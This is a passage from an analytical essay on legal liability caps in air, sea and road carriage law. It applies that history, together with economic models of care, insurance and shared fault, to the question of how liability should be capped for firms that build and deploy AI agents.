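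The usual argument for caps is that carriers could not otherwise buy insurance. Carey writes that without a limit, a shipowner might find no insurer and risk ruin on every voyage, or might pay premiums high enough to noticeably raise the price of goods for consumers. Supporters of the Warsaw Convention made a related argument in 1929, when airlines were small and a single crash could bankrupt one. This argument should no longer apply once the industry matures. It is hard to apply to the largest AI developers, but it may still be reasonable for a young firm that builds agents.

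Evidence from aviation suggests that the insurance argument for caps can also go out of date. In 1981 John Brennan, the head of a group of American aviation insurers, told a conference that unlimited liability to passengers would bring "the smallest, if any, increase in the premiums". Cheng (2004) quotes the remark in *A New Era in the Law of International Carriage by Air*. Cheng had been campaigning for unlimited liability and had reason to welcome the remark, but Brennan's firm would have had to pay the claims. By then insurers had decades of accident records. Insurers of AI agents have very few, so a cap may be more useful to them than it was to Brennan.

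Caps are also supposed to make costs predictable. A carrier that knows the weight of a consignment can work out the most it could owe, whatever is inside. Most goods are worth less than their cap. The American delegation to the Rotterdam talks estimated that the Hague-Visby limit covers the full value of about 90% of US seaborne imports and exports, and the $500 limit about two-thirds. Sturley, who reports these figures, adds that fewer than 1% of shipments suffer any loss or damage. He concedes that valuable cargo is more likely to be stolen or broken, so caps probably affect a larger share of claims than of shipments.

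In *The Bramley Moore*, a 1963 case about a collision involving a barge under tow, the court let the tug's owners limit their liability according to the tonnage of the tug alone. Lord Denning reasoned that a small tug should have a small limit even if it is towing a large liner and does great damage. He admitted that this was not very just, but said that "limitation of liability is not a matter of justice" and that it rested on history and convenience. That is an honest defence of an old rule on which an insurance market depends. A new cap for AI has no such history, so its supporters would have to show that it was convenient for someone besides the firms it protected.

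The remaining argument, uniformity, is the easiest to test. If every country uses the same cap, the parties have less reason to fight over where to sue, and goods can cross borders under one set of terms. But in both air and sea law, the caps did not stay the same across countries for long.

### From gold francs to unlimited liability in the air

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 capped an airline's liability at 125,000 gold francs for each passenger killed or injured. Each franc stood for 65.5 milligrams of gold, nine-tenths pure, so the cap equalled about 237 ounces of fine gold. That much gold was worth roughly $4,900 when the delegates signed the treaty and $8,300 after the United States raised the official price of gold in 1934. The road convention originally used a gold franc too. *CMR*, a textbook chapter on that convention, explains that such units were meant to have the same value in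 every country and relied on a stable gold price.

A protocol agreed at The Hague in 1955 doubled the cap to 250,000 francs, or about $16,600. The United States thought this far too low for its citizens and did not ratify the protocol. In November 1965 it gave six months' notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention. Airlines then agreed among themselves to pay up to $75,000, including legal costs, on journeys that began, ended or stopped in the United States. According to Cheng, they also gave up the defence that they had taken all necessary measures to avoid the accident. The American regulator approved the deal on 13 May 1966, two days before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

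The agreement kept the largest aviation market inside the treaty but ended the uniform cap. Two passengers on the same flight could now have very different limits, depending on whether their tickets included an American stop. In 1971 governments tried to restore a single figure with the Guatemala City Protocol, which set a cap of 1.5 million francs, then about $100,000, that applied regardless of misconduct. The protocol never came into force, which Cheng blames largely on the United States, whose absence from the 1955 protocol had already made later amendments less credible. Other states wanted the same treaty as the Americans and tended to wait for them.

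Meanwhile, governments abandoned fixed gold prices during the 1970s, which made it unclear how to convert gold francs into dollars. The US Supreme Court settled the question in *Trans World Airlines v Franklin Mint* (1984), after the airline had lost 714 pounds (324 kg) of coins and similar items on the way to London. The owner claimed $250,000. The treaty's cargo cap was 250 francs per kilogram, or about 153 ounces of gold for the whole consignment. At the last official American price of $42.22 an ounce, the cap came to about $6,500. At $400 an ounce, close to the market price when the court ruled, it would have been about $61,000.

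The court chose the official price of gold, which the regulator had used to fix a limit of $9.07 a pound. The decision was sensible in the circumstances, because a limit that moved with the gold market would have been hard for either side to plan around. But it left the cap tied to a price at which nobody could buy gold, and inflation reduced the cap's value every year.

The airlines gave up the passenger cap themselves. In November 1992 Japanese carriers waived it for their own passengers, but kept the right to defend claims above 100,000 SDR by showing that they had not been at fault. In 1995 members of IATA, the airlines' trade association, also signed an agreement to waive the Warsaw limits. The Montreal Convention of 1999 made much of this practice treaty law. IATA (2024) tells passengers that no financial limit applies to death or bodily injury. The 151,880 SDR figure marks only where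 strict liability ends. Cargo, baggage and delay still have caps.

Replacing the passenger cap therefore took seventy years, although some governments had considered it too low since the 1950s. Private agreements took less time than treaties at nearly every stage, because they needed only the airlines' consent and the airlines did not want to lose a large customer.

### Montreal's inflation review

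The drafters of the Montreal Convention tried to keep its limits from going out of date as earlier limits had. Every five years ICAO checks how much consumer prices have risen in the countries whose currencies make up the SDR. If they have risen by more than 10% since the last revision, ICAO raises the limits to match. States do not have to ratify the new limits, which take effect unless a majority of states register disapproval.

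The 2024 revision raised the limits by 17.9%, according to Mondaq's *Revised airline liability limits under Montreal Convention take effect on December 28* (2024). Since the treaty was signed, the passenger threshold has risen from 100,000 to 151,880 SDR, and the cargo cap from 17 to 26 SDR per kilogram. ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024) puts the new cargo cap at about $35 per kilogram.

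The review adjusts the caps well for consumer prices, but not for changes in the value of cargo. If the cargo on an average flight became twice as valuable for its weight, the cap would cover half as much of that value, and the review would not raise the cap to match. This is a minor weakness for air freight. It would be more serious for AI agents, whose tasks can become much more valuable within a year while consumer prices hardly change.

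### Rival sea conventions

At sea, each attempt to update the caps added a convention without removing the old ones. The Hague Rules set a cap of £100, but another article says that the treaty's sums are in gold value. In *The Rosa S* (1988), as TT Club reports, the English High Court held that £100 therefore meant £6,630.50 in modern money. Maersk's contract in the tuna case left out the gold article, so the cap there was £100 in ordinary currency. Whether a contract included the gold article could thus change the cap by a factor of 66.

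The Hague-Visby amendments of 1968 added a cap by weight and switched from pounds to gold francs, and a 1979 protocol replaced the francs with the SDR. Many states adopted neither. The United States still uses the limit of $500 per package that Congress chose in 1936, which would be more than $11,000 if it had risen with American prices. The limit is less outdated than that figure suggests, because containers made it economical to ship cheaper goods in smaller packages, and many more packages are now worth less than $500 than an inflation adjustment would imply.

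According to the United Nations, many governments came to see the Hague system as unfair to cargo owners, which led to the Hamburg Rules of 1978. Their caps are 25% higher than those of Hague-Visby. The rules took fourteen years to come into force, mainly with smaller trading nations as members. A status table from UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's trade law commission, shows that China and Japan have never joined, and that France and Germany have signed but not ratified.

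The Rotterdam Rules were meant to replace all three. Delegates spent much of the final stage arguing about caps, but they raised the Hamburg figures by only 4.8% per package and 20% per kilogram. Sturley, who took part, believes many of them cared less about compensation than about showing that the new treaty improved on the old ones. In the *Kirby* case, the owner of the derailed machinery would have recovered about 22% of its loss under Hamburg and 26% under Rotterdam. As part of the same compromise, delegates dropped a proposal to let two-thirds of member states raise the caps by a quick vote. Even if the treaty comes into force, its caps will date from 2008.

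The treaty may never enter into force. It needs twenty parties, and UNCITRAL lists five (Spain, Togo, Congo, Cameroon and Benin), the latest of which joined in November 2019. According to CMI, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries have passed preparatory laws but are waiting for the United States or other European states to ratify first. American ratification has stalled, in part because some port authorities fear that the treaty would leave them worse off. A 1980 UN convention on multimodal transport would have covered journeys like that of the pumps with a single set of rules, but it needs thirty parties and has only about a third of them.

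These treaties failed for many reasons besides their caps, but a country that wanted a higher cap usually had to accept a whole new liability system to get it, and many decided it wasn't worth the trouble. A law on AI agents could keep its caps in a separate schedule that a regulator updates by a fixed formula, so that changing them wouldn't require amending the rest of the law.

### Choosing a unit for AI agents

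An AI agent has no weight to base a cap on. The obvious substitutes are the fees customers pay, a value they declare, the number of records the agent affects, and the computing power it uses. To compare them, suppose the €400,000 loss consists of 800 cancelled appointments, averaging €500 each, across twenty clinics that together pay the deployer €80,000 a year. The rates in the table are invented.

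| Unit | Nearest equivalent in carriage law | Cap for the clinics | Cap after a change that leaves the harm the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, at 2.5 times the annual amount | Hamburg cap on delay | €200,000 | €100,000 if the deployer relabels half the fee as "support" |
| Declared value | Declared value of cargo | €400,000, if the clinics declared that much | The default cap, if they declared nothing |
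| Records, at €300 each | Cap per package | €240,000 | €6,000 if each clinic's diary counts as one record |
| Computing power, at a rate that gives €240,000 today | Cap by tonnage | €240,000 | €60,000 if a new model needs a quarter of the computing |

Carriage law already bases some caps on fees. For late delivery, the Hamburg Rules cap compensation at 2.5 times the freight on the delayed goods, and the CMR caps it at the carriage charges. Invoices are easy to check, and a cap based on fees protects a small supplier from liability far above its earnings. But delay usually does less harm than destruction, and neither treaty uses the price of transport to cap claims for lost goods. The cap also depends heavily on the period over which fees are counted. If the law counted only the fees for the weekend in question, the clinics would recover about €1,100. Free trials and free models would have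 a cap of zero unless the law set a minimum. And if the price of the service halved every year, as can happen with software, the cap of €200,000 would fall to €25,000 in three years, although a missed appointment would cost a clinic as much as before.

Computing power, like tonnage, measures the size of the machine and is a poor guide to the harm it can cause. An agent uses about the same amount to cancel a routine check-up as to cancel an urgent operation. A small model with access to a payment system can cause a large loss, like the small tug towing a liner in Denning's example. The company that runs the model would also supply the measurement, whereas a ship's tonnage comes from an official survey that anyone can look up. Of the four units, computing power would go out of date fastest, and in an unpredictable direction. Better software lets a firm do the same work with less computing,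 but a newer model may use more on a single task because it reasons for longer. Legislators would be tying compensation to a quantity whose relation to value keeps changing, much as the Warsaw drafters unintentionally did with gold.

A cap per record comes closest to matching the harm in the clinic case. It would lose value only at about the rate of inflation, which an index like Montreal's could correct. But it is open to the same manipulation as the cap per package, because the firm that designs the database decides what counts as a record. To address this, the law could follow the container rule in Hague-Visby and count the items listed when the customer hands over the data. A clinic that kept a copy of its diary from Friday evening could then show that it had entrusted the agent with 800 appointments rather than twenty files. A cap per record works badly for harm that involves very few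 records, since an agent that sends €5 million to a fraudster may have touched only one.

Declared value deals with that case, and it goes out of date most slowly because the parties set a new figure with each contract. Carriage law already has answers to false declarations, but customers probably would not declare a value at all, just as shippers do not. People also give agents broad goals, and the man in the Australian gym case could hardly have declared the value of a stranger's place on the waitlist. A law could require the deployer to ask for a figure whenever a customer gives an agent permission to delete data or spend money. The customer would at least be asked while thinking about what could go wrong.

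For contracts between businesses, the most workable arrangement is probably a declared value, with a default cap per record and a minimum sum for each claim. The minimum would cover part of the fraudulent payment, and automatic indexing would keep both amounts up to date. This arrangement would not help a patient, who declares no value and may never learn how the clinic's software counts records. If an agent's mistake injures someone, the history of air travel is a strong argument against any cap.

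Whatever unit a cap uses, the law also needs a way to count incidents. Limits under the shipping conventions apply separately to each "distinct occasion", and Carey expects this to become hard to define when one control centre monitors a whole fleet of crewless ships. The problem is worse with copies of an AI model. Take the 1,000 businesses that each lose €400,000 because their agents share a fault, and suppose that the developer's cap is €300,000 per occasion. The developer could owe €300 million if each failure is a separate occasion, but only €300,000 if the shared fault makes them a single occasion, which would leave each business with €300.

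## What a cap does to the care that parties take

A cap limits what the clinics recover after a failure, and it can also make the failure more likely, because a firm that pays only part of a loss has less reason to prevent it. Economists study this with a simple model. A firm spends x on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending. If an accident does harm h and the law caps liability at L, the firm expects to pay

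x + p(x) · min(h, L)

where min(h, L) is the smaller of the two. The firm chooses the x that makes this total as low as possible. Society would rather minimise x + p(x) · h, because the victims bear whatever the firm does not.

### When a precaution pays

Suppose the harm is 100, and a precaution that costs 5 cuts the chance of it from 10% to 2%. Without a cap, a firm expects to pay 10 if it skips the precaution and 7 if it takes it (5 for the precaution and 2 in damages), so it has a reason to take it. With a cap of 50, the firm expects to pay 5 if it skips the precaution and 6 if it takes it. It therefore saves money by skipping the precaution, even though the precaution would reduce the expected harm by 8 and costs only 5.

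| Cap | Expected cost without care | Expected cost with care | Does the firm take care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| 80 | 8 | 6.6 | Yes |
| 62.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | Indifferent |
| 50 | 5 | 6 | No |
| 40 | 4 | 5.8 | No |

The turning point is the cost of the precaution divided by the cut in probability, or 5 / 0.08 = 62.5. In the same proportions, a precaution against the €400,000 clinic loss would cost €20,000, and the turning point would be €250,000. Two of the caps worked out earlier for the clinics, €200,000 based on fees and €240,000 based on records, are both below the turning point, so the deployer would skip the precaution under either of them but take it under a cap of €300,000.

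A deployer would still take cheap precautions under a much lower cap. If a limit on cancellations per hour cost 1 and worked equally well, the deployer would adopt it under any cap above 12.5.

The turning point also falls if a firm can escape liability by proving that it was careful, as a sea carrier can under the Hague-Visby Rules. A careful carrier then pays only 5, so care is worthwhile at any cap above 50. If the carrier could prove its care only half the time, the turning point would be about 56. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), an economic analysis of parties that cannot pay for the harm they do, shows that fault-based liability gives a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because careful parties escape liability.

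Customers can restore much of the incentive to take care that a low cap removes, if they can tell a careful firm from a careless one. With a cap of 50, a clinic expects an uncompensated loss of 5 if it hires a careless deployer and 1 if it hires a careful one. The clinic should therefore be willing to pay up to 4 more for the careful service, and the deployer needs only 1 more to make care worthwhile. This is a good defence of caps on cargo claims, since many shippers use the same lines repeatedly. But a clinic buying its first agent has little evidence of which deployers are careful, and its patients do not choose the deployer.

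### Firms that cannot pay in full

A firm with few assets behaves as if its liability were capped. Shavell calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. In his example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability like one that causes $30,000. In the table above, a firm with assets of 40 is in the same position as a firm with a cap of 40, so it skips the precaution even if its liability is unlimited.

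A small effect works in the other direction. Care is slightly cheaper for a firm close to insolvency, because the firm cannot later lose to its victims the money it has spent on care. Here this would reduce the expected cost of being careful from 5.8 to 5.7, which is not nearly enough.

Firms can also choose to be judgment proof. Many shipowners put each vessel in a separate company, and an agent builder could do the same with each product.

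How far this applies to AI developers depends on the size of the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) took $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay that much, while several start-ups might go bankrupt. Although Trout works for an AI underwriting company, he found insolvency to be a smaller problem than he had previously argued. The largest start-ups now have several times the revenue they had when he wrote, which strengthens his conclusion. A small booking company that faces a €400,000 claim is a more typical judgment-proof firm.

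Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in reserve. He thinks the race for market share matters more to them. If he is right, the model overstates how much any liability rule, capped or not, can change the behaviour of the leading developers. The model should fit smaller firms better, since a single claim can ruin them.

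### A cap above the firm's assets

Insolvency can be an argument for caps. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reasons that a firm's assets already limit what it can pay. A legislature can therefore improve on unlimited liability by setting a cap well above the firm's assets and requiring the firm to insure up to that amount.

His argument holds under certain conditions. Suppose the law sets a cap of 80 and requires the firm with assets of 40 to insure for all of it. An insurer that charges exactly what it expects to pay out will ask for 1.6 if the firm takes the precaution and 8 if it does not. Since the precaution itself costs 5, the firm pays 6.6 in total if it takes care and 8 if it does not, so it takes care. If an accident happens anyway, the victims recover 80 instead of 40.

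This works only if the premium depends on the firm's care. If the insurer cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, it has to charge them the same, and the firm saves 5 by not taking the precaution. Compulsory insurance can even lead a firm to drop a precaution it would have taken if uninsured. Suppose the precaution costs 3. An uninsured firm with assets of 40 would buy it, because doing so lowers its total expected costs from 4 to 3.8, but a fully insured firm with a flat premium would not. Shavell proves more generally that compulsory full cover leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe care, and to no care if they cannot.

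Insurers often deal with this problem by making the customer pay the first part of any loss. That would not help here, because the firm's own share of the loss would have to exceed 62.5 to justify a precaution costing 5, and the firm has only 40.

The cap must exceed both the firm's assets and the level of liability at which the precaution becomes worthwhile for the firm. With assets of 40 and a cap of 50, the firm would still skip the precaution, even if its premium perfectly reflected its risk. A legislature that looked only at firms' balance sheets could easily set the cap too low.

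In any case, the improvement comes from the insurance rather than the cap. Compulsory cover for the full 100 would give the firm a stronger reason to take care (7 against 10) and compensate every victim in full. Trout defends the cap by arguing that premiums would be prohibitive without one. That is plausible for the catastrophes he has in mind but hard to believe for a €400,000 loss. A developer with assets of 1,000 could pay the whole 100 itself, so in that case the cap only reduces the victims' compensation by 20.

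It is uncertain whether premiums would reflect the care that parties take. Shavell notes that an insurer can easily check whether a firm has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its staff. An insurer could check that the deployer of an AI agent limits cancellations per hour, but would struggle to judge how carefully a developer trained its model. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing responsibility for AI systems, argues that documented and auditable safety features would give insurers the information they need, and that insurers could come to reward specific practices with lower premiums, as they did in cyber insurance. Insurers would still need enough claims to learn how much each practice reduces losses.

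If insurers cannot observe care, the law could admit only firms with substantial assets instead of making insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that this can work better, because the firms that qualify still have their own money at stake. A minimum of 65 would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile, but it would exclude a firm with assets of 40 that was willing to take every precaution and whose expected harm was only 2. This would be a serious drawback in the market for AI agents, because many of the firms that build and deploy them are small.

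### When several firms share the loss

Dividing a loss among several firms weakens their incentives much as a cap does. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this as a free-rider problem in which each member of a team bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only a share of the result. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, set out two assumptions behind the problem: outsiders can observe only the team's total output, and the members' shares must add up to exactly that total. The unexplained clinic loss satisfies both, since nobody can see which firm was careless and the four shares come to 100%.

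Suppose one firm in the chain can take the precaution, which costs 5 and reduces the expected loss by 8. The firm keeps only its own share s of the saving, so it takes care only if 8s is more than 5, or s is more than 62.5%. Under the road convention's rule, which divides unexplained losses in proportion to revenue, no firm in the chain bears that large a share.

| Firm | Share of an unexplained loss | What the firm saves by spending 5 on care | Proportion of losses that must be traceable before care pays |
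|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 50% | 4.0 | 25% |
| Agent builder | 25% | 2.0 | 50% |
| Model developer | 20% | 1.6 | 53% |
| Tool provider | 5% | 0.4 | 61% |

Changing the shares would help only if whoever set them knew which firm could prevent the harm. If two firms could each take a precaution like this one, no division of the loss would give both a reason to do so, because each would need to bear more than 62.5% of it. A cap raises the required share. If the chain's total liability were limited to 80, a firm would have to bear more than 78% of that amount for the precaution to be worth taking.

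The last column of the table shows a possible remedy, in which a firm pays the whole loss when investigators can trace the failure to it and its usual share when they cannot. The developer would then take the precaution if investigators could trace a little over half of the losses that the precaution might have prevented. By making failures easier to trace, good logs can therefore make care profitable for a firm whose fixed share alone is far too small to justify it.

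Another remedy is to make the firms pay more in total than the harm they caused. If each of the four had to pay 100 after an unexplained loss, whichever firm could take the precaution would save the full 8 by doing so. Letting the clinics sue any one firm for everything would not have this effect if that firm could then recover the others' shares, because the loss would end up divided as before. The clinics should not receive the extra 300, or they would profit from failures. Holmstrom concluded that someone outside the team has to run a scheme in which the payments do not balance. Here that would probably be the state, which would collect the surplus as a fine.

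A charge of slightly more than 62.5 per firm would be enough, but the total would still be slightly more than 250 for a harm of 100. Even with the precaution in place, the chain would expect to pay 5 for an expected harm of 2, and some useful services would close. The tool provider might be unable to pay its share. Heavy fines would also give firms that hold the logs another reason to keep quiet about a failure. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work when team members are risk-averse, as small firms often are.

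*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends wider use of punitive damages for AI risks too large to insure. A law that copied the Montreal Convention's ban on such damages would rule this out.

Regulators could also require the precaution directly. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a language-model provider that sells to competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider may invest too little in safety because its customers keep some of the benefit, and Tsoy reports a similar outcome when the provider is liable for accidents. In the model, minimum safety standards raised safety investment, though strict ones reduced profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation could backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference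 to that model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Both results are theoretical, and Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

A regulator has to know which precautions work, which is hard when the technology changes every few months. A rule limiting how many records an agent can delete in an hour might last, because it doesn't depend on how the model works. An inspector can also test it.

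### Evidence from small aircraft and oil wells

There is little empirical evidence on how liability limits affect safety. The most useful studies concern American makers of small private aircraft, and they examine what happened when liability was removed or expanded, not when it was capped.

In 1994 Congress exempted these manufacturers from product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) used this age limit to estimate how liability affects accidents. The manufacturers had built the aircraft decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so any change had to come from owners and pilots. The end of manufacturers' liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Owners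 and pilots apparently took more care because they had less chance of compensation from the manufacturer.

Deployers might likewise supervise their agents more closely if they could recover nothing from the developer. But a developer that hosts its own model can change it at any time, while the aircraft makers could do little about a plane they had sold 18 years earlier. The study does not examine whether the manufacturer becomes less careful, which is the most important question in the developer's case.

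*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) studies the opposite change in the same industry. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. The study estimates that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90%, and that the resulting ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt aircraft, which crash more often. Recession and high interest rates also hurt sales in the early 1980s, so liability may not explain the whole decline. Still, the finding suggests that heavy liability can keep people using older and more dangerous products. For AI, this would matter most if a costly new agent were safer than the software or person it replaced.

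Research on pollution points the other way. Trout cites Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) and Boomhower's (2019) study of oil and gas drilling as strong evidence that firms take less care when they can escape liability through insolvency. Insolvency is closer to the effect of a cap, since an insolvent driller and a capped carrier both leave part of the damage to others. Trout also cites Boomhower's study as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

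It is hard to tell from accident records in shipping, airlines and nuclear power how liability caps affect care. A nuclear operator may have capped liability, but it also works under strict licensing, so a good safety record is weak evidence of the cap's effect. Airlines gave up their passenger caps in the 1990s, when flying had already been getting safer for decades for other reasons. To isolate the effect of a cap, a study would need to compare similar operators whose limits changed at different times while inspections and technology stayed the same.

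### Is a cap a subsidy?

Liability affects how much of an activity takes place as well as how carefully firms work, so a cap can do harm even if it leaves care unchanged. A service should go ahead only if it is worth at least 7, the cost of the precaution plus the remaining expected harm. With a cap of 50, a careless firm expects to pay only 5 of the 10 in expected harm, and its victims bear the rest. A service worth 6 would then earn the firm a profit of 1 but cause society a net loss of 4.

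Critics therefore call a cap a subsidy, and they are right when the victims are outsiders, who don't get a lower price in exchange. The subsidy is largest for the most dangerous services. With a cap of 80 and a 2% chance of an accident, it is worth nothing to a service that could do at most 80 of harm, 0.4 to one that could do 100, and 18.4 to one that could do 1,000.

Trout replies that advanced AI may benefit many people who do not pay for it, which justifies keeping premiums affordable. The principle is sound, since governments subsidise vaccines for the same reason. He also argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would only reduce developers' activity, without making them more careful. The model can produce this result. Raising the cap from 80 to 100 leaves care unchanged and increases the firm's cost from 6.6 to 7. But he gives no data for the $200 billion figure, and less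 activity is the right outcome if a service does more harm than good.

Outside benefits justify some support, but a low cap is a poor way to provide it. Suppose a booking agent is worth 5.5 to its operator and another 3 to people who never pay for it, perhaps because waiting lists get shorter. Under full liability, care and damages would cost the operator 7, so it would stay out of the market. A cap of 50 would bring it in, but without the precaution, so society would bear costs of 10 for benefits of 8.5. A grant of 2 combined with full liability would bring the operator in and lead it to take the precaution, providing the same benefits at a cost of 7. The grant would have to come out of a public budget, where voters could see it, whereas a cap costs the treasury nothing and leaves patients to bear the losses above it.

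## How a party loses its cap: misconduct, knowledge and the court record

Claimants bear the losses above a cap only while the cap applies. Under most carriage conventions, the liable party must pay in full if its conduct was bad enough, and lawyers call proving such conduct "breaking the cap". The Montreal Convention's cap on cargo claims is an exception, because it applies even if the airline's own staff destroyed the goods on purpose. The tests in the other conventions range from one under which shipowners often lose the cap to one that claimants almost never satisfy.

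### From "privity or knowledge" to recklessness

The Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, the American law that ties a shipowner's cap to the value of the damaged ship, has the easiest test for claimants. The owner loses the cap if the accident happened with its "privity or knowledge". *Without Limits?* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, explains that courts first decide whether negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused the accident, and then whether the owner was involved in that failing or knew of it. Claimants have to prove the cause, after which the owner has to prove that it was neither involved nor aware. When the owner is a company, the knowledge of its officers, managing agents and supervising employees counts, including those who work ashore. For deaths and injuries, what the ship's master knew before the voyage began also counts.

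British law once had a similar test, "actual fault or privity", under which owners could lose the cap merely for being inattentive. In the 1960s the *Lady Gwendolen*, a ship owned by the Guinness brewery, hit an anchored vessel in thick fog on the Mersey. The ship's radar was on, but the master was not watching it. The brewery had not instructed him on using radar or shown him an official notice on the subject, so the court refused to cap its liability.

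Wilful misconduct is harder to prove. Under Article 25 of the Warsaw Convention of 1929, an airline lost its cap if it caused the damage by wilful misconduct, or by fault that the local court treated as equivalent. English and American judges have taken wilful misconduct to mean that someone knew they were doing wrong or did not care whether they were. The claimant has to prove it, but can rely on the misconduct of any employee or agent doing their job, such as a pilot or a baggage handler.

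The CMR, the road convention, copied this wording into Article 29, and national courts have interpreted it differently. Suppose thieves take a one-tonne pallet of phones worth €500,000 from a lorry that the driver left overnight in an unguarded lay-by. The CMR's cap would be 8,330 SDR, or about $11,000. A Dutch court would very probably apply the cap, because since 2001 the Dutch Supreme Court has required proof that the carrier knew damage was considerably more likely than not. German courts long treated gross negligence as equivalent to wilful misconduct. A 1998 statute replaced gross negligence with recklessness, but German judges still expect the haulier to explain its security arrangements and may infer recklessness if it cannot. France kept the gross negligence standard until 2009. In England, the Court of Appeal decided in 2007 that a lorry driver who fell asleep at the wheel had not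 committed wilful misconduct.

The CMR usually gives the owner a choice of countries in which to sue, including those of collection and delivery. Insurers of stolen cargo therefore preferred Germany, and hauliers tried to sue first by asking a Dutch court to declare that the cap applied. German courts would not let these declarations block a claim for damages until 2013, when the European Court of Justice held that the two kinds of action concern the same dispute. The side that sues first now has a large advantage. If a law removed an AI firm's cap for "serious fault" but left each country to define the term, firms and claimants would race to sue in the same way, over services sold in dozens of countries.

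The test in the LLMC, the convention on a shipowner's total liability, is the hardest of the four to meet. Article 4 removes the cap only if the liable party caused the loss by its own act or omission, and either intended the loss or acted recklessly, knowing that such a loss "would probably result". Carey describes this as a bargain in which shipowners accepted higher caps that could almost never be removed. The convention also moved the burden of proof to the claimant.

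| Test | What breaks the cap | Whose conduct or knowledge counts | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Limitation Act | Involvement in the failing, or knowledge of it | Officers and supervising staff, at sea or ashore | The owner must disprove it |
| Warsaw, original text | Wilful misconduct or a local equivalent | Any employee or agent doing their job | Claimant |
| CMR | The same words, with different national readings | The same | Claimant, though German courts expect the haulier to explain itself |
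| LLMC | Intent, or recklessness with knowledge that such loss is probable | The liable party itself; in a company, those who direct it | Claimant |

Courts have read Article 4 strictly. In a case about the collision that sank the *Leerort*, Lord Phillips thought an owner would lose the cap only if it had foreseen the very loss that occurred, not just that kind of loss. In 2021 the assembly of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a resolution calling the test "virtually unbreakable". Under the resolution, the required fault is greater than gross negligence, and the conduct of the master and crew is irrelevant.

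The resolution also says that the cap should fail at the point where insurance fails, but in a Canadian case a fisherman kept the cap and lost his insurance cover. While working on the *Realice*, he twice cut a submarine telephone cable that had caught in his gear. He had seen a map in a local museum with "abandoned" written beside a line, and did not check any further. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2014 that he had not intended to cause the loss, since he thought the cable was useless, and it capped his liability at C$500,000 for about C$1 million of damage. It also held that his conduct was wilful misconduct under his insurance policy, so the insurer owed nothing and he had to find the money himself. The cable company could not recover half its loss because of the cap, and he probably could not pay the other half.

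### The *Titanic* and two airliners

Few cap disputes reach a final ruling, and the best-known one, over the *Titanic*, did not. After the ship sank in April 1912, the White Star Line asked a New York court to cap its liability at about $92,000, against claims of about $16 million. The cap was the value of what remained, which was the lifeboats and the money that passengers and shippers had paid for the voyage. The Supreme Court agreed in 1914 that a foreign owner could use the American cap. The remaining question was what the line had known, and the claimants had promising evidence. J. Bruce Ismay, the line's chairman, was on board, and the captain had handed him an ice warning some hours before the collision. But the claimants settled before the judge decided, for about $664,000, which was about seven times the cap and 4% of what they had claimed. The court closed the case in July 1916.

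Korean Air Lines Flight 007 strayed into Soviet airspace on 1 September 1983, and a fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. The airline's liability was capped at $75,000 a passenger. The families first argued that the airline had lost the cap because the notice on its tickets was printed too small, but the US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1989. Later that year a jury in Washington found wilful misconduct, after the families' lawyers argued that the crew realised their navigation was wrong and flew on rather than return to Alaska. The jury also awarded $50 million in punitive damages, which an appeal court struck out in 1991 while upholding the finding of wilful misconduct. Families then had to prove their own losses in separate trials, and the last Supreme Court ruling came in 1998, almost fifteen years after the crash.

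The jury had to infer what the crew knew, because the Soviet Union had secretly recovered the flight recorders. Russia released the tapes in 1993. Investigators from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, then concluded that the crew had left the autopilot in the wrong mode, or engaged the right one too late, and had not noticed for more than five hours. Those mistakes were gross carelessness rather than knowing misconduct. Any sensible rule would have fully compensated the families, but they seem to have won full compensation on a mistaken finding of fact, and only because the airline could not produce the evidence that might have cleared it.

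The Lockerbie families had documents to rely on. A suitcase bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 on 21 December 1988 and killed 270 people, eleven of them on the ground. American rules required the airline to match bags to passengers and to search any bag whose owner was not on the flight. Pan Am had been X-raying such bags instead, and claimed that an official had told it this was enough. A jury in New York found wilful misconduct in July 1992. A divided appeal court upheld the verdict in 1994, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1995. Pan Am's insurers reportedly paid about $500 million in all. Under the cap of $75,000 per passenger, the families of the 243 passengers would have received about $18 million.

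### A ship sunk on purpose

Carey counts only two cases in which a claimant has successfully relied on Article 4 of the LLMC. In one, the owner and skipper of a French fishing boat set a course against the traffic in the Dover Strait to reach the fishing grounds before his rivals. He then went below and fell asleep, leaving a 17-year-old deckhand in charge, and the boat hit a tanker. The judge compared this to driving the wrong way along a motorway.

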